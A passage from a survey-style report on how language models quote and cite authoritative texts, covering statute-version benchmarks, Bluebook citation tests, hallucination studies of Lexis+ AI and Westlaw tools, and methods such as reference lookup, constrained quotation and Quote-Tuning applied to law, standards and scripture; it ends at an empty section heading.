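Web search helped some models a great deal and others very little. On questions about older law, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events happened after October 2014 than when they happened earlier. Prior and colleagues suggest that web searches favour current versions of a statute. Filtering by date avoids this, but someone who asks about an email sent "last month" would first have to supply the date.

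Two Chinese benchmarks test knowledge of statute versions more directly. *LexKairos* (2026) includes questions on when a version took effect and which version was in force on a given date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) contrasts China's Civil Code with the statutes it replaced. For example, the earlier Succession Law let only the descendants of a dead child inherit in that child's place, and the Code extended this right to the children of a dead sibling.

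Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much models' legal answers worsen when they are given the wrong version of a statute. They gave 13 open models the sections that a Thai court had relied on, first as they stood on the day of the decision and then as they stood in September 2026. A panel of three stronger models graded the answers out of 10, using the marking scheme of the Thai bar exam. The average score fell by 0.25 with the current text in cases where the law had been amended. It fell by 0.79 in cases where Parliament had repealed the law and there was no current text to supply.

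The entire drop in scores on amended law came from the 428 cases in which the amendment had changed the relevant rule, where scores fell by 0.45. A very small edit can change a rule. Section 116 of the Thai Bankruptcy Act once protected good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections". A 1999 amendment replaced these words with "Section 115", and buyers lost their protection from section 114. A model that quotes the new sentence perfectly can still get an older case wrong.

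In the other 331 cases, only the wording had changed, so using the current text did no harm. The change would still matter in a quotation. For example, the section on dividing property after a divorce used to refer to "the man and the woman" and now refers to "each spouse". A brief about a 2014 divorce that quoted the new words as the law of that time would misquote the statute, even though its argument would be sound.

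Checking section numbers reveals little of this. Where the rule had changed, citation F1 fell by only 0.04, because the models cited nearly the same sections with either text. The problem is also common, because about half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed. Only nine of the 53 legal benchmarks they reviewed record which version of a statute an answer relies on.

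### Writing the citation correctly

American lawyers also have to follow the Bluebook, a citation manual of more than 500 pages. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl, 2025) tested whether models can follow it too. The prompts supply the details of a source, so the model only has to arrange them correctly. In May 2025, five models got between 69% and 74% of 866 tasks exactly right. Giving the rules to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its accuracy to 77%.

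In a 2026 revision of the study, six newer models averaged 42.6%, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest at 51.3%. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because the test changed. The new version adds citations from law review footnotes, which have their own rules and use small capitals, and its main score leaves out tasks in which a model only fills a gap. On the rules for briefs and memoranda, the subject of the original test, the six models averaged 57.7%.

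The last column of the table is for a system in which the model only identifies the parts of a citation and an ordinary program formats them.

| Citation type | Six models, no rules given | GPT-5.6 Sol, no rules given | GPT-5.6 Sol, rules given | Six models with formatting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 42.6% | 42.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% |
| Printed state statutes | 46.6% | 33.3% | 62.3% | 74.2% |
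| Electronic statutes | 6.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 58.3% |

Citations of electronic statutes must state how current the database is, using little-known abbreviations. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the rules did not improve its performance on these citations. When the researchers supplied the parts of each citation, the formatting program made no errors on the main test and got 98.2% of 228 new citations right. The remaining errors therefore come mostly from how the model interprets the request.

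Most errors in citation form would not stop a reader from finding the source, but some point to the wrong edition. One model wrote "2 U.S.C. §§ 275-276" when the source was U.S.C.A., a commercial edition with annotations.

### Telecom specifications and building codes

Technical standards also use nested numbering. 3GPP, an alliance of standards bodies, divides its mobile network specifications into numbered clauses and subclauses. *MM-Telco* (2025) describes three kinds of cross-reference in them. A specification may refer to a clause in the same document (Clause 4.3), a clause in another document (Clause 5.2 in TS 39.402), or a whole document (3GPP TS 23.501). If the reference names only a document, the reader has to find the relevant clause.

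Tests on these specifications mostly score answers to questions. TeleQnA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, includes some on standards. *MM-Telco* has multiple-choice questions that require information from several specifications. A model can choose the right option without identifying the clause that supports it.

*CellularS2-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing quotation, because one of its tasks requires an answer that appears word for word in a single clause. But the answer may be only a short phrase, such as part of a definition, so a high score would not show that a model can reproduce the whole clause or name its number. It is unclear whether any test asks for the full text of a numbered clause and scores the wording, as LawBench does for statutes.

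A system can also give useful answers that are unsafe to quote. *TelcoAI* (2026), a search system for 3GPP specifications, instructs its model to base answers on the retrieved text but also to present numbers "in a rounded and easy-to-read format". Rounding suits an engineer who wants a quick explanation, but if a clause sets a limit of 2.515 and the answer gives 2.5, the answer misstates the requirement.

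Work on building codes has a similar focus. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) deals with systems that answer builders' questions in ordinary language, and stresses that the answers depend heavily on finding the right passage. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) is about interpreting Hong Kong's fire safety code. A model could explain a rule about fire doors correctly but cite the wrong clause number.

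SearchFireSafety, a Korean benchmark from 2026, includes the relevant provisions in its reference answers, according to the review by Akarajaradwong and colleagues. It gives the date of the text it used but does not record which version each answer relies on, so some answers may become outdated when the rules change.

### Access to the text of standards

US federal statutes have no copyright, so many websites carry them and training data can contain many copies. Anyone can download 3GPP's specifications for free, which may be one reason so much research on standards uses them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and many other bodies sell their standards. ISO's free previews usually stop after the definitions, before the clauses that set requirements. For example, readers have to pay for clause 7.1 of ISO 9001, on resources.

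A model trained on public web pages will encounter clauses of technical standards mainly in summaries, course slides and unauthorized copies. These often paraphrase the text or follow an older version. The model may learn what a clause is about without learning its wording, and if someone asks for a quotation, it may produce a paraphrase in quotation marks.

The paywall also makes that error harder to catch. Tables of contents are usually public, so a program can check whether a clause exists and whether its heading matches, but it needs a licensed copy of the right version to check the wording. Similarly, a program can't check pincites against free case-law databases that lack page numbers.

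Copyright is an obstacle for researchers as well. They could buy a standard and test models on it, but they might need the publisher's permission to release the reference text, and without that text others could not repeat the scoring. They could instead publish a fingerprint of each clause, a short code calculated from its normalized text. Others could then test for an exact match, but they could not count the wrong words or see whether an error changed a requirement.

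The text of some standards that have become law is easier to obtain. Governments often adopt a privately written building or safety standard by referring to it in a regulation. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a US appeals court held that a nonprofit could post such standards online for noncommercial use. A checker that uses these copies still has to know which edition the government adopted, because the publisher may have issued a newer one since.

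## Legal research tools that search before they answer

Lawyers have searched commercial databases of case law for decades. In late 2023, the two companies that dominate this market, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), added language models that search the databases and write answers from what they find. This retrieval grounding should prevent most of the citations that models invent when answering from memory, because the model receives real cases along with the question.

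### From question to linked answer

The companies publish few details, but such tools generally work in four steps:

1. A search program compares the lawyer's question with the documents in the database, by keywords, by meaning or both. To compare meanings, it converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's.
2. The program keeps the best matches and extracts the passages that seem most relevant.
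3. A language model receives the question and these passages and drafts an answer.
4. The tool links the answer to its sources. It may also check them with a citator, a service that records whether later courts have overruled a case.

The search can find the wrong passage. When someone asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by a different judge (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The order has about 900 words, uses "judge" nine times and concerns a plaintiff named William Luther, so its embedding was probably close to the question's.

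A passage on the right subject may also no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI stated a California rule from *Arturo D.* that let police search a car for a driver's identification documents. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned the rule. A similarity search will often find the overruling case, because a court that overrules a decision has to discuss it. A search can also retrieve similar wording from another jurisdiction or statute. A question about bankruptcy court deadlines produced an answer about tax court deadlines.

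The model can misread a passage even when the search finds a good one. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case.

### 202 questions for three products

A Stanford-led study found these mistakes in the first systematic test of the companies' tools. Several of its researchers had worked on Dahl's study of models answering from memory. The team publicly registered its 202 questions in March 2024, before the test, so it could not later choose the questions that made the tools look worst.

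They tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's own guides for lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without search. The questions were of four types:

- 80 on general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam
- 70 whose answers depend on the court or the date, such as questions about overturned cases
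- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight meant for solar panels can be charged with theft
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer correct if it was factually right and relevant, and grounded if it also supported its key statements with valid sources. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it agrees with the documents the search found, but here an answer that faithfully repeated an overruled case would not count as grounded. The study illustrates the labels with a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

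| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | correct | grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning | correct | misgrounded | hallucinated |
| Yes, with no source | correct | ungrounded | incomplete |
| No | incorrect | not graded | hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | refusal | not graded | incomplete |

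"Hallucinated" therefore covers both false statements about the law and misrepresentation of real sources. The labels were fairly consistent. When another grader scored 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades, the final labels matched 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
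| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions without a full answer. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so retrieval seems to have cut the rate by 10 percentage points. But the tool answered fewer questions, and Magesh and colleagues found that the answers it gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and gave the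 commercial tools no such instruction.

Westlaw's longer answers had more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, and its rate of errors per word had stayed the same, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination instead of 17% (1 − 0.83^(350/219), assuming errors occur independently). So length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

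The tools also tended to fail at different steps. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, whereas Westlaw's tool often found useful cases and then misread them. Identifying these causes involved some guesswork, since the tools list the documents they found but do not show which passages the model received.

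### A company's promise becomes a court's ruling

One of Westlaw's answers cited *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc.*, 487 F. Supp. 2d 593, a 2007 decision involving the company behind the online world Second Life. According to the answer, the court "recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for digital content they created or owned there.

The citation leads to a real case with the right name, and page 595 of the opinion contains nearly the same words. But in that sentence the judge was only reporting that Linden, the defendant, "announced that it would recognize" this protection. Westlaw's tool attributed Linden's statement to the court, so a lawyer who copied its sentence into a brief would be presenting a company's promise to its customers as a federal court's ruling.

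A program that compared the words after "recognized" with the opinion would find a perfect match. To catch the error, someone has to read the start of the original sentence.

Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake with a Missouri law against sleeping on state land. It described the law as in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down. A court usually describes a law before ruling on it, so a tool can report that description accurately and still be wrong about whether the law is in force.

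### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In the company's *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who runs Practical Law, wrote that Ask Practical Law AI was not built for research into cases and statutes and was designed to decline questions outside its own materials. This is a fair explanation for why 62% of its answers were incomplete.

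LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that the team had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers added the tool to the study within days. Colbert had been confident that the results would be positive, but the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Ask Practical Law AI.

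Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, responded that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise the Stanford figure from 42% to only 67%, still well below 90%. The rest of the difference must come from different questions or more lenient grading. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their rates as estimates for lawyers' everyday searches. They released half of their questions, along with the tools' answers and the grades, so others can check their work, while Thomson Reuters kept its test data private.

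Jeffrey Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis, told LawSites that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate of hallucination and that the researchers were using a wider definition of it. LexisNexis promises "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that a linked citation leads to a real document. If the tool cannot validate a citation, it leaves out the link. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

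Dahn had also spoken of reducing hallucinations "to nearly zero", but in that interview he meant made-up cases and statutes. His claim and the study's 33% could both be true, since the study used a wider definition. That definition is more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to read the linked cases, because a real case can still be the wrong authority.

Pfeifer also pointed out that LexisNexis had released a new version in late April 2024, just after the test. The researchers agree that their results do not cover that version. Despite its objections, LexisNexis (2024) cited the study as evidence that Lexis+ AI outperformed its competitors.

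### Later tests

The products have changed a great deal since then. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran a newer test in July 2025, reported in *VLAIR* (2025). Large law firms contributed 200 research questions with model answers. Three specialized legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions, as did ChatGPT with web search and a group of lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

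| | Specialized legal tools | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% to 81% | 80% | below all the AI products |
| Quality of sources | 6 points above ChatGPT on average | lower | below all the AI products |
| Overall score | 74% to 78% for all four AI products | same range | 69% |

ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized tools, whose databases mainly helped them cite better sources. ChatGPT's sources scored better only on questions that needed very recent information, because it could search the open web.

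An accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained hallucinations, since graders could give partial credit. The lawyers may have lost points because their shorter answers left out parts of the model answer. They also received fewer zeros than the AI products.

The Vals test made one part of the search easier by including with each question an instruction on where to look, such as "Search federal case law to answer this question." In the Stanford study, finding a source from the right jurisdiction was part of the task. Scores on the 14 Vals questions that involved more than one jurisdiction were 14 points lower on average than on the others, although ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds.

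Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results of Vals AI's legal research benchmark, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If companies with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

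Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers, but in practice lawyers use these products and can correct errors in the output. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Schwarcz and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of people working with AI. Law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both AI tools improved the quality of the work. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while o1-preview introduced some hallucinations. The participants were students who knew they were in a study, so they may have checked their sources more carefully than a busy lawyer would.

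### Unchecked answers in court

Two federal cases from 2026 involve people who did not check the AI's work. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, the Sixth Circuit found errors in briefs prepared with CoCounsel. The attorney had left staff to supervise the AI. According to LLRX, the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that citing real cases did not excuse the attorney.

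The second case is *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in New York issued an order on October 2. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, writes that the author of the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir presents the case as a courtroom example of the failures in the Stanford study, but does not say which Westlaw tool it was or how many of the propositions were wrong.

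Neither case shows how often the current tools make mistakes, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have written with them. But *Farris* does show that false quotations can still reach a court through a tool with access to the full text of the cases.

### Which errors remain

Retrieval works best against fabricated citations, because a tool that links every citation to a document in its database has nothing to link to when a case does not exist. Magesh and colleagues give no separate rate for invented cases, but none of their 16 published examples of errors by the Lexis and Westlaw tools involves an invented case. The protection is incomplete, since they also mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 in 2024.

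A legal research tool can link to real documents and still describe text that does not exist. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The idea seems to have come from a 1996 court opinion that the search had found. A retrieval tool already has the source text, so it could check its quotations automatically.

Outdated law is harder to catch. A citator can flag an overruled case, but Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and then left out citations with a warning flag. This may make matters worse, because the reader would still get the bad rule but not the citation that could have exposed it.

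Misrepresentation is the hardest error to remove, and reading every cited case to catch it takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing an AI product without developing hard metrics. Checking the answers took so much work that the firm had difficulty measuring any efficiency gains.

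## Systems that copy the text instead of recalling it

Even when a search supplies the right text, as in the commercial legal tools and the Gemma test on the Quran, the model still writes the answer and can change the words it quotes. In a safer design, the model only chooses a passage and ordinary software copies the words. Other methods let the model write the quotation but restrict the model's output or train it to quote accurately.

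| Method | What the model writes | What is certain about the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by address | a reference, such as 2:255 | It matches the stored text |
| Line selection | line numbers in a supplied document | Each line matches the document |
| Constrained quotation | the quotation, one permitted word at a time | The words occur in the source |
| Citation feature of a model service | pointers to supplied passages | The words come from a supplied passage |
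| Training to quote | the quotation, without restrictions | Nothing, until a program checks it |

### Lookup by address

Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* (2024) describes a simple version from Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the documents into passages and gives each one a unique reference.
2. A search program finds passages related to the question and gives them to the model with their references.
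3. The model writes an answer and marks each quotation with the reference of its passage.
4. The software discards any quoted words that the model wrote, looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage. If the reference does not exist, it rejects the quotation.

In a test of GPT-4 on 60 questions, every displayed quotation was exact, but 8% were irrelevant. The share of answers with false statements in the model's own prose fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers to about one. The software does not check this prose, so the improvement may be due to the new prompt or to chance.

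Yeung found it difficult to create references for documents without clear sections and for collections with several revisions of one document. Scripture and statutes already have references, although a statute's reference also needs a date.

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on British clinical guidelines. It numbered every line of a guideline and asked the model for the smallest set of lines that answered a question. Software then assembled the answer from those lines. This worked better than asking the model to copy the relevant sentences. The best results included up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. On the longest documents, the model did better in some respects when it first drafted an answer from memory and then selected sentences from the guideline to support or correct it.

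An answer that copies its source word for word can still be dangerous if it leaves out a line. The guidelines averaged ten words per line or fewer, so some sentences probably ran over several lines. If the model selected the line with a drug's dose but not the next line, which made an exception for kidney patients, the answer would be accurate but unsafe. The same could happen with a statute whose exception is in a separate subsection.

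### One Quran question, step by step

Suppose someone asks such a system, "What does the Quran say about people who pray?"

1. A search program compares the question with all 6,236 verses and gives the model the five closest ones, with their numbers.
2. The model outputs only "107:4".
3. The software checks that sura 107 has a fourth verse. It has seven verses, so the reference is valid.
4. The software copies 107:4 from its stored English translation and displays it with the reference.

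The reader sees "So woe to those who pray". The wording and reference are correct and the verse is complete, but the sentence continues in 107:5, "who are heedless of their prayer". Without that clause, the verse seems to condemn everyone who prays.

The software could store the two verses as one passage, but someone would first have to find every place where a verse misleads on its own. It could also display the neighbouring verses with every answer, which would make all of them longer.

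The check in step 3 only catches references that do not exist. If the model wrote 107:9, the lookup would fail, but if it wrote 106:4 by mistake, the software would insert a genuine verse about food and safety.

An exact lookup can also use the wrong edition. If a model trained mostly on English Bibles requests Psalm 23:1 from a database with the Septuagint's numbering, it gets "The earth is the Lord's", which is Psalm 24 in most English Bibles. Displaying the edition next to the quotation would give the reader a chance to notice the mismatch.

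### IslamicFaithQA

A search may also return five verses that do not answer the question. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does better when it can search again. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual technical name for retrieval grounding.

Their benchmark, IslamicFaithQA, has 3,810 items in Arabic and English, each with one short correct answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from existing datasets and graded the models' answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates hallucination from abstention. The table gives the averages for the two languages when models answered without retrieval. The last column is correct answers divided by attempts.

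| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48% | 26% | 26% | 65% |
| ALLaM-7B | 38% | 58% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 22% | 45% | 33% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22% | 25% | 54% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 61% | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 8% | 77% | 64% |

Qwen3-14B was about as reliable as Fanar-2-27B when it answered, but it answered less than a quarter of the questions. Some of the unanswered questions may not be deliberate refusals, because every model's output length was limited, and a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before answering.

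In ordinary retrieval, a program searched the Quran once and gave the model the five closest verses. In agentic search, the model had four tools, which let it search the whole Quran by meaning, search within one sura, get a description of a sura, and read a verse by its number. It could therefore look up a promising verse before answering.

One question was when the time for the dawn prayer begins. Qwen3-4B confused dawn with sunrise when it used ordinary retrieval, but with agentic search it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited Quran 2:187.

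| Model | Without retrieval | After extra training | Ordinary retrieval | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 21.9% | 30.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 35.4% | 38.2% | 41.2% | not reported |
| ALLaM-7B | 37.8% | 39.6% | 40.8% | not reported |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7% | not trained | 51.5% | 57.3% |

The researchers trained the three smaller models on Islamic questions before adding retrieval, so the baseline for those models is the second column. Ordinary retrieval added 1 to 8 points. Agentic search added another 10 for Qwen3-4B and 6 for Fanar-2-27B. The smallest gains may mean little, since Bhatia and colleagues give two Arabic scores for Fanar-2-27B without retrieval, 48.2% and 50.4%, which differ by 2.2 points.

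For Qwen3-4B, agentic search used about three times as many tokens as ordinary retrieval and took 3.45 seconds per question instead of 0.52. Most people would accept that delay, but the extra computation would noticeably raise costs for a service with millions of users.

The study does not give hallucination and abstention rates for the systems with retrieval. It describes 36 questions that Qwen3-4B failed with ordinary retrieval (24 unanswered, 12 wrong) and answered correctly with agentic search. These must be a small sample, because a 10-point gain on 3,810 items means nearly 400 more correct answers. The sample also leaves out any questions that the model answered correctly with ordinary retrieval but incorrectly with agentic search, so it can't be used to measure how much hallucination fell.

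GPT-4.1's grades matched human judgments on 79% of a 200-item sample. It compared each answer with the reference answer but did not check the cited verses, so a correct answer with an irrelevant verse could get full marks. The answering model still wrote the final answer itself, so it could misquote a verse it had just read. More than a quarter of the questions concern inheritance law, and many of these need hadith or legal works that the search did not cover.

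### Fanar-Sadiq

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant that sends each question to a tool suited to its type. A language model sorts questions into nine types, including requests for Quran verses (such as 2:255), questions about religious rulings, and inheritance calculations. If the model's confidence is below 50%, a second program compares the question with stored examples of each type.

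This routing was correct for 90.1% of 705 real user questions. GPT-5 scored 89.3% on the same task, a difference of about six questions. Only about 33 of the questions were requests for Quran text, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how well the system recognizes them.

When someone asks for a specific verse, the system finds the sura and verse number, checks that they are valid, and returns the stored Arabic text with a link. It accepts forms such as "2:275" and "Al-Baqarah 275". If a sura's name is misspelled, the system chooses a similar one. It can choose the wrong sura, because names such as an-Nahl (the Bee) and an-Naml (the Ant) differ by one letter in English.

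The software uses an even stricter method for supplications, the prayers that Muslims say on particular occasions. A search produces a numbered list of up to five occasions, and the model answers with the matching numbers or "none". The software then returns the stored Arabic text, translation and source, so the model can't change the prayer, although it can still pick the wrong occasion.

For whole suras and questions about numbers, such as how many verses a sura has, a specially trained model writes a database query. It got all 62 test requests for verses or groups of verses right, but with so few requests, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. On counting questions, it got 57 of 74 right without worked examples and 70 with five examples. The database counts correctly, but it returns a wrong answer if the model writes the wrong query.

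The system controls answers about religious rulings less tightly. The model writes them from retrieved documents and can call the verse lookup for exact wording. The system also checks quotations after the model writes them. Abbas and colleagues report no separate test of this check and list stronger checks on hadith quotations as future work.

| Benchmark | Fanar-Sadiq | Fanar-2-27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
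|---|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicFaithQA | 65.4% | 48.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| Religious rulings, mainly on finance | 65.1% | 44.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% |
| Islamic culture | 85.5% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| Inheritance | 72.2% | 63.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Islamic ethics | 94.2% | 83.2% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

The other models had no search or tools, so the table compares a complete system with models answering from memory. Fanar-Sadiq's clearest lead is on IslamicFaithQA. Fanar-2-27B's score in that row equals its Arabic score in Bhatia's study, so the row may cover only the Arabic questions. With agentic search, Fanar-2-27B reached 54.4% in Arabic, 11 points below Fanar-Sadiq.

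Fanar-Sadiq did much worse than GPT-5 on inheritance questions, even though it has a calculator for the shares. Abbas and colleagues suggest that it can calculate the right shares and then choose the wrong multiple-choice option. Something similar may have happened on IslamicMMLU, where it matched 93.2% of verse numbers to the right text, although a lookup in its own database could have answered every question.

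### Ansari AI and GPT-4o

A 2025 pilot study, *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, suggests that access to trusted texts does not by itself improve citations. It compared Ansari AI, the assistant that searches Islamic texts before answering, with GPT-4o and Fanar on writing prompts taken from Islamic blogs. AI agents checked the citations and scored the results.

| System | Citations | Islamic accuracy |
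|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.38 | 3.93 |
| Ansari AI | 3.32 | 3.68 |
| Fanar | 1.82 | 2.76 |

The difference between GPT-4o and Ansari AI on citations is too small to rank them. Ansari AI won 116 of 200 side-by-side comparisons of qualities such as tone, depth and originality, the most of any system. Its near-perfect scores on IslamicMMLU came from multiple-choice questions, whereas writing an article also requires deciding what to cite.

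### Limiting the model to words in the source

A model can also write an exact quotation itself if software limits its choice of words. Before each word, the software finds every word that would continue a passage in the source and blocks all the others. If q is the quotation so far and A(q) is the set of permitted next words, the new probability of a permitted word w is:

P′(w | q) = P(w | q) / (sum of P(v | q) for every v in A(q))

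Suppose the source is the King James Version and the model has written "The LORD is my". It gives "shepherd" a probability of 60%, "guide" 20%, "light" 10% and "rock" 10%. The King James Version never continues these words with "guide", so the software blocks that word. The probability of "shepherd" rises to 75%, and "light" and "rock" rise to 12.5% each. Real systems do this with tokens instead of whole words.

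The model can no longer invent wording, but it can switch to another verse. If it were quoting Psalm 23 and chose "light" after "The LORD is my", it would continue with Psalm 27. To prevent this, the software has to limit the quotation to the verse the model has named.

The limit does not stop a model from quoting too little. "There is no God" appears word for word in Psalm 14:1, but the verse says that the fool says this in his heart. Software could require whole verses, but the example from sura 107 shows that even a whole verse may not be enough.

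*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters that used this method. GopherCite searched Google and wrote many candidate answers, each consisting of a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it. A second model, trained on human preferences, chose the best candidate.

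Human raters judged whether the claim was a plausible answer and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions of GopherCite met both conditions on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions where the second model scored its answers lowest, the rates for the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

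Exact wording contributed little to these results on its own. After brief training, the model already quoted exactly about 75% of the time without the limit. A version with the limit but without this training met both conditions in only 20.7% of its answers to the explanatory questions. Another version without this training wrote its claim first, and then a program searched for similar sentences to use as evidence. It reached 42.1%, partly because it could choose from eight attempts.

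GopherCite achieved its best score on factual questions with 64 candidate answers per question, and people compared more than 33,000 pairs of answers to train it. The limit itself needs much less computing power, but it requires control over how the model chooses each token, which commercial services rarely allow.

GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A quotation can support a false claim if the source is wrong or describes a fictional world. This problem matters less for scripture and statutes, where the question is often what the text says.

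### Training a model to quote more

Quote-Tuning uses neither a search nor a limit on words. Instead, it trains a model to repeat more of the text it has memorized. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, had models write several answers to each prompt and measured how much of each answer appeared in Wikipedia:

QUIP = (25-character strings in the answer that appear in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

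They then paired answers of similar length and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher score. This needed no human ratings.

| Task and model | Before | After | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage, Llama 2 7B | 25.7% | 59.2% | 130% |
| Answering questions, Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9% | 54.5% | 56% |
| Answering questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% | 43.0% | 30% |

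The widely quoted 130% increase applies only to the first task, where about 41% of the strings still did not match Wikipedia. The training lowered scores on four standard tests of general ability by less than two points each. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

In one example, the original model gave LeBron James as the player with the most MVP awards in American professional basketball. After training, it correctly gave Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used Wikipedia's wording for much of the answer.

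A string of 25 characters is only about five words, so a model could get a high score by joining fragments of different articles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. The score also does not identify sources, because the matching program uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that shows whether a string probably occurs in a collection but not where.

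A match with Wikipedia would be a poor test of accuracy for scripture. The misprinted commandment "Thou shalt commit adultery" has 26 characters and appears in Wikipedia's article on the 1631 Bible, so it should get a perfect score. A useful checker would need to compare each quotation with the cited verse in a particular edition.

### Citation features of model services

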